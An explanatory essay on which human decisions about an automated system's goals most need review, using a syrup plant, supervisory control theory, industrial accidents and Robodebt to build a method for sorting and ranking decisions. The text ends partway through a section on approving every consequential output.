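# Which human decisions about an automated system's goals most need oversight

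## How people direct automated systems

An automated system is software or machinery that carries out many actions without a person choosing each one. Examples include chemical plants, share-trading programs and hospital alert software, whether or not they use artificial intelligence. The people who run such a system mostly set its goals and limits, and work out what happened when it behaves unexpectedly.

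Suppose a food plant heats a tank of syrup with steam. People set the goals and limits, and a controller, which is a small computer, makes the routine adjustments. A thermometer reads the temperature once a second. The controller compares each reading with a target of 80 °C and adjusts the steam valve slightly to correct any difference. It does this 86,400 times a day without anyone's approval. An operator in the control room chose the 80 °C target. An engineer decided that the syrup must never pass 85 °C, where it spoils, and that an alarm should sound if the reading passes 83 °C. A manager decided that the plant should make syrup, and at the lowest cost.

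The manager chose the objective, what people tell the system to achieve. The engineer's 85 °C is a constraint, a limit the system may not cross while pursuing the objective. The operator's 80 °C is a setpoint, the value at which a controller must hold a measured quantity. The 83 °C is a threshold, the score or reading above which a system acts or raises an alert.

Constraints and setpoints are easy to confuse. Skogestad (2011), in *Economic Plantwide Control*, a textbook chapter on designing the controls of a whole chemical plant, separates them with the example of a car. The speed limit is 80 km/h, and a driver in a hurry sets the cruise control to 75, because neither the speedometer nor the cruise control is exact. He calls the gap the backoff and puts a price on it:

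Backoff = |constraint − setpoint|

Loss = λ × backoff

λ is the value of moving one unit closer to the limit. If the tank's thermometer can be wrong by 2 °C and the controller can stray by 3 °C, the backoff, or distance kept from the limit, has to be 5 °C. If λ is $2 an hour per degree in better output, the backoff costs $10 an hour. Somebody decided that the backoff was worth the money, though quite possibly nobody recorded the decision in those terms.

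### Supervisory control

Researchers call this way of working supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) give a strict definition in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a 1983 workshop. One or more people set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it. The computer itself closes the control loop, measuring, acting and measuring again without waiting for them. The name comes from an analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

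Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five roles: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Planning means working out what the process can do and choosing goals and limits for it. Teaching means turning the plan into instructions the machine can carry out, such as typing in 80 °C. Monitoring means watching the automatic operation and making small corrections. Intervening means stopping a task, or taking over by hand in an emergency. Learning means using the experience to plan better next time. The list varies slightly between publications. Sheridan's *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984) adds a step between monitoring and intervening, in which the supervisor discovers that the machine has failed or finished. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) still uses the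 five-part version, applying it to programmers who supervise AI coding agents.

People perform these roles at very different rates. Sheridan and Hennessy draw them as three loops. The inner loop consists of monitoring and small adjustments, with little or no delay. The intermediate loop consists of intervening and then re-instructing the machine. In the outer loop, learning feeds back into planning only at long intervals. The tank's operator might glance at the temperature forty times in a shift, take over the valve once a month, and reconsider whether 80 °C is a sensible target once a year.

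The rare roles contain nearly all the decisions about goals, but not all of them. Sheridan and Hennessy put setpoint changes in the inner loop, as part of monitoring, yet a setpoint specifies the controller's goal. An operator who lowers the tank from 80 °C to 79 °C to suit a thinner batch of syrup is making a nearly routine adjustment, but lowering it to 70 °C to save steam changes the plant's trade-off, even though the keystrokes are much the same.

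In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, an essay on the years from 1940 to 1985 and what followed, Sheridan (2020) recalls that analysts long and readily took a system's goals as given and measured performance against them. He argues that once computers took over the execution, the human supervisor kept only planning, goal-setting and teaching, and that the last human role might be deciding what is good. This creates a problem, he notes, because it is hard, perhaps impossible, for supervisors to state their criteria exactly, and nobody can properly evaluate the system without those criteria.

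### From a cost function to a valve

A chemical plant may have thousands of measurements and control loops, and no single program runs them all. Engineers split the work into layers that operate at different speeds. The layers and time scales below are Skogestad's; the last column applies them to the syrup plant.

| Layer | Time scale | Decision at the syrup plant |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Weeks | How many tonnes to make this month |
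| Site-wide optimisation | A day | How to share the steam among the plant's units |
| Local optimisation | An hour | The most profitable tank temperature, 80 °C |
| Supervisory control | Minutes | The steam flow that will hold 80 °C |
| Regulatory control | Seconds | The valve position that gives that flow |

(Process engineers use "supervisory control" for one layer of the control system. Sheridan's term covers the human activity of directing the whole thing.)

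The top three layers deal with money. Skogestad condenses the purpose of the plant into a cost function, a formula that turns any way of running the plant into one number to minimise:

J = cost of feed + cost of energy − value of products

Feed is the raw material, and J is the plant's net cost in dollars per second, so a negative J means the plant is earning money. J excludes fixed and capital costs because no action taken within the hour will change them. The full problem is to minimise J while meeting every constraint, including those on safety, product quality and the environment. People usually make the optimisation decisions by hand. Some software recalculates the best setpoints automatically, but Skogestad reports only a few applications, mostly in refineries.

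J does not appear in the two lower layers. Their main job is to track the setpoints they receive from above, which is how Skogestad defines "control" in his 2025 course slides, *Plantwide process control*. Some engineers have proposed merging all the layers into one that minimises J directly. Skogestad advises against this, arguing that a merged controller would need a detailed model of the whole plant and would be slow, fragile and expensive to maintain.

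The separation works well, but it also means that the lower layers carry out an error made near the top without correcting it. Suppose the syrup plant's feed costs $500 per hour at any temperature. At 70 °C the energy costs $50 per hour and the product sells for $760, so J is −210. At 80 °C the energy costs $90 and the product sells for $820, so J is −230, and the hotter setting is better by $20 per hour. Now suppose that someone enters energy in the price list at twice its true price. J comes out at −160 for 70 °C and −140 for 80 °C, so the optimisation picks 70 °C. The supervisory layer finds the steam flow for 70 °C, the regulatory layer finds the valve position, and the tank stays at exactly 70 °C. No alarm sounds, because every reading matches its target, and the plant earns $20 an hour less than it could until somebody corrects the price.

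A wrong limit can do more damage than a wrong price. At the true prices, J keeps falling as the syrup gets hotter, and the formula has no term for spoilage, so only the 85 °C constraint stops the optimisation from raising the temperature further. If the engineer types 95 by mistake and moves the alarm to match, the usual five-degree margin gives a setpoint of 90 °C, and the controller will hold the syrup accurately at that temperature and spoil every batch.

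A human shift crew told to heat syrup to 90 °C would probably call someone instead of complying. Sheridan and Hennessy make a related conjecture that the chance of losing control through an inappropriate action rises with the number of levels, the span of control and the time the process takes to respond, unless subordinates interpret the general command in light of local conditions. A temperature controller does not interpret its commands. A reviewer would not find the mistake by reading the valve records either, because the reasons for a decision lie one level above it.

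People also have to keep revisiting the objective as conditions change, even if they got it right at first. The syrup plant should run for efficiency when product prices are low, but when prices are high enough, it should push as much as it can through its tightest bottleneck, which calls for different setpoints and different constraints to watch. In Skogestad's view, no single control design stays optimal as prices and disturbances change.

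### What automation leaves to people

Faults in the lower layers tend to show sooner, because a reading drifts away from its setpoint, but there are exceptions. When scale builds up on the tank's heating coil, the controller opens the valve wider to compensate, and the temperature stays at 80 °C until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can camouflage a failure by working against it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is already beyond control and a person has to take over.

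Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought designers had put the operators of automated systems in a bad position. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder to do well.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a controller may have become a novice again. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. They also lack a feel for the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30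 minutes before their shift to develop that feel, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

People also have trouble monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. People can only judge, at a more general level, whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need people to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

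Her paper is a short argument based on other people's experiments and some observations from industry, so it does not measure the size of these effects in a working plant, but the mechanisms are plausible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that, because monitoring is weak, effective supervision has to shift to planning and teaching before the work starts and to learning after it ends. The paper also cautions that Sheridan's framework was developed around physical systems with a clear ground truth. A good thermometer can show whether the tank is at 80 °C, but many automated systems have no comparable way to check the result.

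An operator who only sets goals and never handles the valve may slowly lose the knowledge needed to choose a good setpoint, so Bainbridge's argument applies to goal-setting as well as to emergencies.

### Control and oversight

Watching a tank is a different activity from reviewing the decision to run it at 80 °C, though people commonly call both "oversight". *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. It describes control as operational, taking place before or during operation and aiming to prevent failures. Oversight is either part of policy and governance or takes place after the fact, and it often works by detecting failures, repairing them or giving people reasons to avoid the next one.

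At the tank, the controller and the automatic steam cut-off are forms of control. A monthly review of spoiled batches is oversight, and so is a second engineer's review of a proposal to raise the 85 °C limit. Manheim and Homewood stress that oversight can prevent a failure only if some form of control backs it. The second engineer's review can't prevent a failure if the new limit takes effect regardless of what the engineer concludes.

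The boundary between oversight and control depends partly on what counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with human inspectors at the end, which can be described either as a machine overseen by inspectors or as a single system of machine and people with its own internal control. They leave that choice to management but insist that it affects how people run the system. They are also wary of the phrase "human in the loop", because a person whose job is to approve a result that the process has already determined gives only the appearance of oversight.

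Many automated actions also happen too fast for anyone to oversee them as they occur. Their example is a car's fuel injection, whose limits engineers have to set in advance. The same is true of the tank's valve, but a person can review the decision behind its movements. Oversight of such a decision means review by someone other than the person who made it, with the power to stop, change or reverse it.

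Suppose a plant can spare one experienced engineer for an hour a day. At a minute each, the engineer could check 60 of the day's 86,400 valve adjustments and would learn very little. In the same hour, the engineer could review three setpoint changes at twenty minutes each, or carefully examine one proposal to raise the temperature limit. A large plant produces far more such proposals than its reviewers have hours, along with disputes over how to trade one aim against another and readings that nobody can explain, so it has to choose which human decisions to review.

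## Sorting routine execution from decisions about goals

Someone has to list the points where people make decisions before anyone can choose which decisions to review. The simplest way is to start from one automated action and work backwards. The syrup plant's steam valve opened slightly because the thermometer read 79.6 °C and the setpoint was 80 °C. An operator can change the setpoint, a technician can recalibrate the thermometer, and an engineer can change how sharply the controller reacts to a difference. The 80 °C setpoint came from a calculation of the most profitable temperature, so the list must also include everyone who can edit the price list, the cost function or the 85 °C limit. The search ends at a choice that no earlier setting or instruction determined, such as the manager's decision to make syrup as cheaply as possible.

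Tracing actions misses any setting that had no effect that day, so a second pass lists everyone with permission to change the system's settings, including contractors and the supplier. A third pass checks that list against last year's change records. Asking the night shift what they do when the system gets something wrong may also reveal a workaround that nobody wrote down.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, recommends starting in much the same way with any hazardous process. The first step is to identify everyone whose choices help control it. The next is to establish what each person is trying to achieve, what they can change, and what they can find out about its true state. The last item is easy to neglect, even though an accountant who edits the energy price may never see a tank temperature.

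Job titles are a poor guide to who belongs on the list. A technician with access to the right file may have more influence over a system's goals than the director who approves its budget. Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, complained in *Administrative Behavior* that people think of decision-making as setting overall policy. In a passage reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks, he argues that deciding happens throughout an organisation as much as doing does.

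### Points that are easy to miss

Targets and weights (numbers that fix how much one aim counts against another) are easy to find, because they have names and usually an owner. Other points are less obvious:

- Default values. Suppose the supplier's software averages the tank's temperature over ten seconds before comparing it with the alarm level. Nobody at the plant chose ten seconds, but it delays every alarm, and leaving it alone is a choice.
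- Training labels. Software that learns from examples aims at whatever the labels record, so the person who marks past batches "good" or "spoiled" is setting its objective.
- Alert suppressions, which stop an alarm from sounding while the condition behind it continues.
- Overrides, as when an operator distrusts the thermometer and works the valve by hand.
- Exception rules, such as an instruction to let small batches skip a quality check.
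- Editable parameter files. Many programs read their numbers from a file when they start, and an employee of the investment firm Two Sigma altered trading models by editing stored parameters.
- Staff pay that depends on what the system produces.

Pay belongs on the list because people tend to run a system in whatever way earns them a bonus. Goff, Wilday and Holroyd (2015), in *Creeping Changes*, describe BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion in 2005 killed 15 people and injured nearly 200. BP based bonuses partly on safety performance, which it measured by injury statistics. Such figures mostly reflect slips, trips and falls, so a site could score well on them while the risk of an explosion grew. Goff and colleagues list many other failings at the refinery, so the bonus formula was at most part of the cause. But it defined what counted as safe, and nobody would have found it by searching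 the control software.

### The four tests

The next step is to sort the changes that people can make at each point by asking these four questions in order. The first yes makes the change a goal decision, and the remaining questions can be skipped. If all four answers are no, the change is routine execution.

1. Does the choice change what counts as success? The manager might tell the optimisation to maximise tonnes of syrup instead of minimising cost.
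2. Does it change how much of one aim the system gives up for another? Raising the limit from 85 °C to 86 °C buys output at a higher risk of spoiled syrup.
3. Does it settle the meaning of something unexpected? The reading jumps to 88 °C for two seconds and falls back. If the operator puts this down to a loose wire, nobody will look for a surge of steam.
4. Does it outlast the case in hand? Draining one cloudy batch is a single action, but an instruction to drain every cloudy batch from now on will decide cases that nobody has seen yet.

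The question about duration is meant to catch trade-offs that look too small to notice in a single case. It concerns lasting changes in how the system treats later cases. Replacing a pump with an identical one, which process-safety engineers call a "replacement in kind", doesn't count. The new pump lasts, but the system treats later cases as it did before.

A small change to the tank's setpoint can be routine and a large one can be a goal decision, even though operators enter both in the same field on a screen. A plant can separate the two by writing a step limit beside the field, so that operators may change the setpoint by up to one degree but must put larger changes through the tests. Choosing the limit is itself a goal decision, because it sets how much operators may trade away without asking.

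People who want a change have a reason to call it routine. European banks and their supervisors face this problem with the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. EBA (2026), a report by the European Banking Authority, describes three groups of changes to those models. Material changes need the supervisor's approval, some lesser changes need two months' notice, and the rest need notice only afterwards. The bank classifies each change first and must choose the stricter group when in doubt. During the two months' notice, the supervisor can reclassify a change as material, which blocks it until the supervisor approves it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) explains that the groups let supervisors concentrate on changes that could materially alter a bank's capital requirement or the performance of its models.

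Goal decisions then go into a register. An entry for the spoilage limit might read "85 to 86 °C, 4 March, to raise output, proposed by the process engineer, approved by the quality manager, trade-off." It should also give the last value that a reviewer approved. Routine changes also need a log, but a plain one is enough. According to MPO's *Regulatory Perspectives*, a column in the medical-device trade press, when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a modified device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also wants a description of the earlier modifications that needed no clearance, so that the agency understands the whole device.

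### Twelve decisions sorted

The decisions below are invented. The third column gives the first question that gets a yes.

| Sector | Decision | First yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | Lower the tank from 80 °C to 79 °C for a thin batch | None | Routine |
| Industrial control | Replace a failed thermometer with an identical one | None | Routine |
| Industrial control | Raise the spoilage limit from 85 °C to 86 °C | Trade-off | Goal decision |
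| Industrial control | Silence the 83 °C alarm until the end of the shift because it keeps sounding | Disputed | Hard case |
| Trading | Restart a trading program after a market holiday, following the checklist | None | Routine |
| Trading | Double the penalty for risk in the score that the program maximises | Trade-off | Goal decision |
| Trading | Put an unexplained run of losses down to bad data and leave the program running | Unexpected event | Goal decision |
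| Trading | Re-estimate the program's parameters each month with an approved formula | Disputed | Hard case |
| Clinical | Dismiss an infection alert after examining the patient and finding the cause that the alert's instructions describe | None | Routine |
| Clinical | Dismiss the same alert and tick "don't show again for this patient" | Outlasts the case | Goal decision |
| Clinical | Train the alert to predict transfer to intensive care instead of infection | Success | Goal decision |
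| Clinical | Accept the supplier's default alert threshold | Trade-off | Goal decision |

Silencing the alarm should count as routine if its cause is known and recorded, and as a goal decision if not. It can look routine in either case, because the silence ends with the shift, the operator stays in the room, and a control room full of pointless alarms is itself dangerous. If the cause is a faulty sensor already booked for repair, the operator has decided nothing new. But an operator who doesn't know why the alarm keeps sounding is deciding to treat it as a nuisance, and up to 28,800 readings will then pass without a warning in an eight-hour shift.

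The monthly re-estimate is harder to classify, though it seems routine as long as nobody has any discretion over it. On a literal reading it fails the test of duration every time, because the new parameters will govern every trade for a month and may change how much risk the program takes. But nobody chooses those parameters. Somebody approved the formula that produces them, and running it is no more a decision than letting a thermostat switch the heating on. Approving the formula was a goal decision, and so is any departure from it, such as when a researcher drops a turbulent week from the data or looks at the new parameters before deciding whether to use them.

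### Simon's programmed decisions

Simon had earlier distinguished programmed from non-programmed decisions. Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, quote his definitions. Decisions are programmed to the extent that they are "repetitive and routine" and people have worked out a definite procedure for them, and non-programmed to the extent that they are "novel, unstructured and consequential". Simon thought of these as two ends of a continuum.

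He also split decision-making into three phases: recognizing that a decision is needed, working out the possible actions, and choosing one. This helps explain why interpreting an anomaly is a goal decision. When the tank reads 88 °C for two seconds, the hard part is deciding whether there is a problem and, if so, what kind. Once the operator has called it a loose wire, the response more or less follows, so a reviewer who sees only the work order for the wire has missed the decision.

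Simon's distinction between programmed and nonprogrammed decisions is a poor sorting rule on its own, because whether a decision follows a procedure doesn't determine whether it is about goals. Repairing a pump that leaks in an unfamiliar way may take ingenuity without changing anybody's goals. A manager who renews a risk limit every January by signing a form is making a decision about goals, even though the process is routine. Similarly, Gorry and Morton class choosing a factory site as strategic but largely structured, their word for programmed, and scheduling jobs on machines as everyday work that still needs judgement.

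This second dimension comes from Robert Anthony, a Harvard management scholar who sorted managers' work by its purpose. His category of "strategic planning", deciding on an organisation's objectives and on the resources and policies for reaching them, comes close to goal-setting. But Anthony associated it with a small number of senior people, which leaves out the technician with the parameter file.

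Gorry and Morton also observed that the line moves. Reordering stock had once taken a well-paid middle manager, but by 1971 companies were using a formula that on average did better for standard items:

Order size = √(2 × yearly demand × cost of placing an order ÷ yearly cost of storing one unit)

If the syrup plant uses 10,000 sacks of sugar a year and pays $50 to place an order and $4 a year to store a sack, it should order 500 sacks at a time. If someone enters the storage cost as $1, the order size becomes 1,000. The manager's judgement about how much stock is too much is now a number in a settings file, and whoever enters it sets the size of every later order. Automating a decision often replaces many small choices with one decision about goals.

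### Hollnagel's four layers

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's Extended Control Model divides the control of any activity into four layers. *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, by Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, applies them to driving. Tracking is keeping the car at its speed and in its lane, with movements that take less than a second and need no conscious attention. Regulating is setting the speed and position to aim for, which takes from a second to a minute. Monitoring is watching the car, the traffic and the signs, and making plans for the layers below. Targeting is choosing the destination and the criteria for the drive, such as the arrival time, which takes a few minutes and happens mostly before the journey starts. Automation is common in tracking but scarce in monitoring and targeting.

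All four layers run at once, which Simon's scheme does not show. A driver who learns halfway through a trip that the meeting starts earlier has a new target and may overtake more riskily to meet it. Goal decisions can therefore arise during routine execution, when nobody has set aside time for them. Hollnagel (2024) adds that people who set the conditions for others' work learn the results late, sometimes years late, after others have filtered and interpreted them.

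The model complicates sorting because each layer supplies goals to the one beneath it. If every choice that sets a target counted as a goal decision, picking a speed for the next bend would be one. The tests avoid this problem because they concern success for the system as a whole. The model also has no separate layer for anomalies.

Sorting real work into the layers is also laborious. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, by Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, sorted the work of airline crews in a flight simulator. Three researchers developed the classification using recordings of two crews, trying both three and five layers before they agreed on four. For a second experiment, they renamed two layers and later split planning into short-term and long-term.

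In that second experiment, an engine overheated soon after take-off from Amsterdam, lightning struck the aircraft, and a storm was closing in on the airport. Experts scored nine crews on how well they thought ahead. The four best-scoring crews diverted to Brussels. Four of the other five landed at Amsterdam, and the fifth tried twice to land there before going to Brussels. Some of the lower-scoring crews were preoccupied with the engines and the descent, and discussed where to land only when they were close to Amsterdam. The sample was small, and avoiding Amsterdam was one of the six items on the experts' list, so the result is partly built into the scoring. Still, it illustrates how people can make a decision about goals without ever discussing it, as when a crew carries on towards Amsterdam or a plant's staff leave a default unchanged.

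### When small changes add up

The main objection to this kind of sorting is that no clear line separates routine execution from decisions about goals. The syrup plant's operators are allowed to move the setpoint by one degree without review. Ten such moves, each made for a sensible reason, take the tank from 80 °C to 70 °C without review, although a single ten-degree move would have required it. The lower temperature costs the plant $20 an hour at the prices used earlier.

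Rasmussen argues that this kind of drift is normal. People vary how they work from day to day, and because managers press for lower costs and everyone prefers less effort, these variations gradually move the work towards the limit of what is safe. His example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment, trucks carried excess loads, passenger numbers were too high, and managers had moved the ship to a port with a different berth and put the crew under time pressure. Each choice made sense to the department that made it, but nobody in any department could see the whole situation.

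Goff and colleagues call the general problem creeping change. Small changes add up to a large one, but nobody assesses the risk because no single step seems to need it. *It All Adds up...the Impact of Cumulative Changes on Safety and Production* (2022) describes how a series of changes to a refinery's aviation fuel production let a corrosion inhibitor into the product. An aircraft lost power just after take-off in Australia in December 1999, and the contamination grounded up to 5,000 others.

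Rasmussen also found it hard to isolate decisions at all in his field studies, because experienced people choose among familiar actions by know-how and seldom deliberate. This is a good reason to list the points where an operator can change the system instead of listing decisions. A setpoint field, for example, records a new value whether or not the operator deliberated.

The usual reply to the problem of drift is a cumulative limit, which measures each change from the last value that a reviewer approved instead of from yesterday's value:

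|new value − last approved value| ≤ cumulative limit

With a cumulative limit of two degrees, operators can lower the tank from the approved 80 °C to 79 °C and then to 78 °C. The next step, to 77 °C, goes to review even though it is only one degree, because it would put the tank three degrees from the approved value. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change*, a non-binding guide for device makers, addresses the same problem (a 510(k) is an application to market a device as equivalent to an existing one). According to JD Supra's summary of the 2016 draft, makers should compare the changed device with the version the agency last cleared, and assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. European banks may not split one material change to a model into several smaller ones.

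Counting changes to different settings together requires a common scale. One option is to express each change as a share of its own limit, add the shares, and send any total above 1 to review. If the setpoint has moved by 1.5 of its allowed 2 degrees and the heating time has been cut by 2 of its allowed 4 minutes, the total is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, so the changes go to review. This method is crude because it assumes the effects add, when a cooler tank and a shorter heating time might together do far more harm than either change alone would suggest.

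Each approval also resets the baseline for measuring later changes. Once a reviewer accepts 77 °C, operators can go down to 75 °C before another review, and a series of reasonable approvals can take the tank to 70 °C. The FDA's comparison has the same feature. National Law Review's *Letter to File or New 510(k)* explains that the "original device" is usually the one in the maker's most recent clearance. A register that keeps the first approved value beside the latest one makes this slower drift visible.

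Rasmussen would expect people to adapt to the limit as well. He argues that when designers widen a safety margin, people tend to use up the extra room. An operator under pressure to save steam may come to treat 78 °C, the lowest that needs no review, as the normal setting.

A cumulative limit also misses changes that nobody recorded. PTQ (2026), a refining trade magazine, describes how written procedures and actual practice drift apart through routine events, such as when replacing equipment alters the start-up sequence before anyone revises the document. Conditions can also worsen without anyone making a change. Fuel leaks on the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft rose fourfold between 1983 and 2006, to about 40 a year, and Goff and colleagues report that nobody noticed because nobody had analysed the trend. In 2006 one of the aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14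 people.

Goff and colleagues recommend watching for this kind of drift by tracking trends in the data and occasionally bringing in someone new to look. At Texas City, maintenance workers' trailers had been placed close to hazardous equipment during shutdowns for 30 years, and they were a major reason so many people died. The trailers were in plain view, but nobody who worked there had ever questioned their location.

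## Ranking decisions by how much oversight they need

One way to rank the goal decisions in the register is to estimate how much loss an hour of review would prevent. The estimate starts with the loss to expect if nobody reviews the decision:

Expected loss = chance the decision is wrong × reach × loss per action

A decision counts as wrong if a well-informed reviewer would have stopped or changed it. Reach is the number of automated actions a goal decision governs before anyone revisits the decision. The loss per action is how much worse each of those actions is than it would have been under the right decision. An existing threshold may already imply a figure for this loss.

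Review prevents only part of this loss, because reviewers miss some errors and can't repair every error they find. The value of their time is therefore:

Value per hour = expected loss × share of the loss averted ÷ hours of review

Both formulas also work for a single routine action, which has a reach of 1.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, use the same kind of formula to decide which of an AI assistant's answers people should check. They multiply the chance that an answer is wrong by how fixable the error is and how much it matters, then divide by the effort of checking. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, against a queue that put the most likely errors first. If reviewers had time to check only a fifth of the answers, both queues would give them nearly the same number of wrong ones. But they could correct about 102 of the errors in the formula's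 queue from the available evidence, compared with about 43 in the other. No human reviewers took part, and the researchers planted the errors, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real work.

How fixable a goal decision is depends largely on when it is reviewed. A review before the decision takes effect can prevent all of the loss, while one two months later can prevent only the loss still to come.

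### How reach grows

Reach = actions per day × days until someone corrects the error

An error can go uncorrected long after someone notices it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which searched for overpaid welfare benefits, relied on one choice about how to estimate income. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. If this figure didn't match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits while unemployed would seem to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year.

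The Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to 526,000 people. It was being heavily criticised in public by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report, but the government went on raising debts from averaged income until November 2019. By then, tribunals had struck down averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The decision kept affecting people for almost three years after its faults were public knowledge, so an estimate of a decision's reach should cover the time until the organisation would realistically reverse it.

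### A worked comparison

Suppose a company's software pays 10,000 supplier invoices a day. One payment in 1,000 is wrong, and each mistake costs £50 to fix, so mistakes cost £500 a day. Checking a payment takes one minute, so checking a day's payments takes about 167 hours. If the checkers catch half the mistakes, they save £250 a day, or £1.50 per hour of review.

The finance director also wants to change the software's target so that it pays every invoice immediately to collect early-payment discounts. There is a 5% chance that this is a mistake. If it is, the company will lose £2 in interest on each payment for the 60 days it takes someone to find out and change the target back.

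Expected loss = 0.05 × (10,000 × 60) × £2 = £60,000

A careful review of the target takes 20 hours. If it averts half the expected loss, it is worth £30,000, or £1,500 per hour, a thousand times the hourly value of checking payments. The review is worth more because a bad target affects 600,000 payments, even though it costs far less per payment than an ordinary mistake and takes 1,200 times as long to review.

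### When routine actions come first

Now suppose one payment in 10,000 sends £1 million to a fraudster and the company can't recover it. (The rate is unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic simple.) The expected loss is £100 per payment, or £1 million a day. Checkers who catch half of these frauds prevent £500,000 of losses in the same 167 hours, or about £3,000 per hour, so checking payments now ranks above reviewing the target.

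In general, checking routine actions comes first when:

(expected loss per routine action × share averted ÷ time to check it) > (expected loss from the goal decision × share averted ÷ time to review it)

If both kinds of review avert the same share of the expected loss, their ranking depends only on the size of that loss and the time the review takes. The target takes 1,200 times as long to review as a payment, so payments come first if the expected loss on each one is more than £50, which is 1/1,200 of the target's £60,000. Ordinary mistakes cost an average of 5p per payment, and the frauds cost £100.

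This condition sets the order of reviews, but even the first may not be worth doing. Paying a checker £30 an hour to avert £1.50 an hour in losses wastes money. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the statistician W. Edwards Deming's test for routine checks. A company should check every item if the error rate is higher than the cost of checking one item divided by the cost of a missed error, and none otherwise.

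In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit, and a faulty one would have cost $30 to repair later. The break-even error rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were faulty, so the company wasted $17.76 on each 60-circuit television. In another example, checking a department store's transaction cost $0.25 and a mistake cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. Since 0.1% of the transactions were wrong, the store should have checked them all.

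Even when the rule calls for no inspection, the company still has to inspect enough items to know that the error rate is steady. Papadakis, an inspection specialist, tried the rule on several manufacturing cases and found that it worked, but that some of them needed full inspection indefinitely.

### Losses the formula leaves out

Some decisions deserve review even if the formula ranks them low, for example because the harm can't be undone. An average treats one loss of £1 million like 20,000 losses of £50, but a company can learn from the first few small losses, while the large one may bankrupt it. Money can't repair some harms. In 2020 the Australian government cancelled the debts it had based on income averaging, but the royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

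Reversibility already influences where people require approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reversibility, risk and sensitivity as grounds for deciding when a person must step in. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined published workflows for AI agents that write software and found human approval in 36% of them, mostly before actions that were destructive, financial, external or on live systems.

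The other reason is harm to people who have no say in the decision. Suppose the finance director instead decides to pay every invoice on the last permitted day. The company gains, so it estimates the expected loss as zero, even though some small suppliers may run out of cash.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, found a similar gap in what companies tell investors. They compared 1,901 incidents in which AI systems caused harm with the risks that the companies involved had reported in US securities filings. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned no risk of that type in its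 filings before or after. Companies only have to report what matters to investors, so they may track more of these harms internally. But an estimate that starts from the company's own losses will tend to miss them.

A simple solution is to keep a separate list of decisions that always get a review, whatever their rank. The list has to be short, or it will use up all the reviewers' time.

### The case for approving every consequential output

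Many people would object that a person should instead approve every output that seriously affects someone, because harm falls on individuals and reviews of overall performance can hide it. Suppose software reads 1,000 scans, five of which show a rare cancer. If it misses all five and gets the rest right, it is still 99.5% accurate. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) is about failures of this kind. A doctor who looked at every scan might find the five cancers.

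There is also a moral argument for oversight, which would hold even if the software never made a mistake. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can treat each case on its own merits. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that someone sentenced to life in prison, or refused cover for a life-saving treatment, is owed a decision by a person who takes responsibility for it. *AllotNet* (2026) applies this idea to a model for allocating humanitarian aid, which may queue people for human review but may not reject anyone by itself.

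Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) give this position a technical basis in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. They classify systems by the number of points at which a person's answer can change the result, other than by stopping the machine. "Trivial monitoring" has no such points. For example, a route planner could offer a driver one route to accept or reject. An "endpoint action" has one point, at the end, where the person's answer is the output. Here the planner could offer several routes to choose from. "Involved interaction" has several points, with the machine working in between, so the planner could take the driver's instructions throughout.

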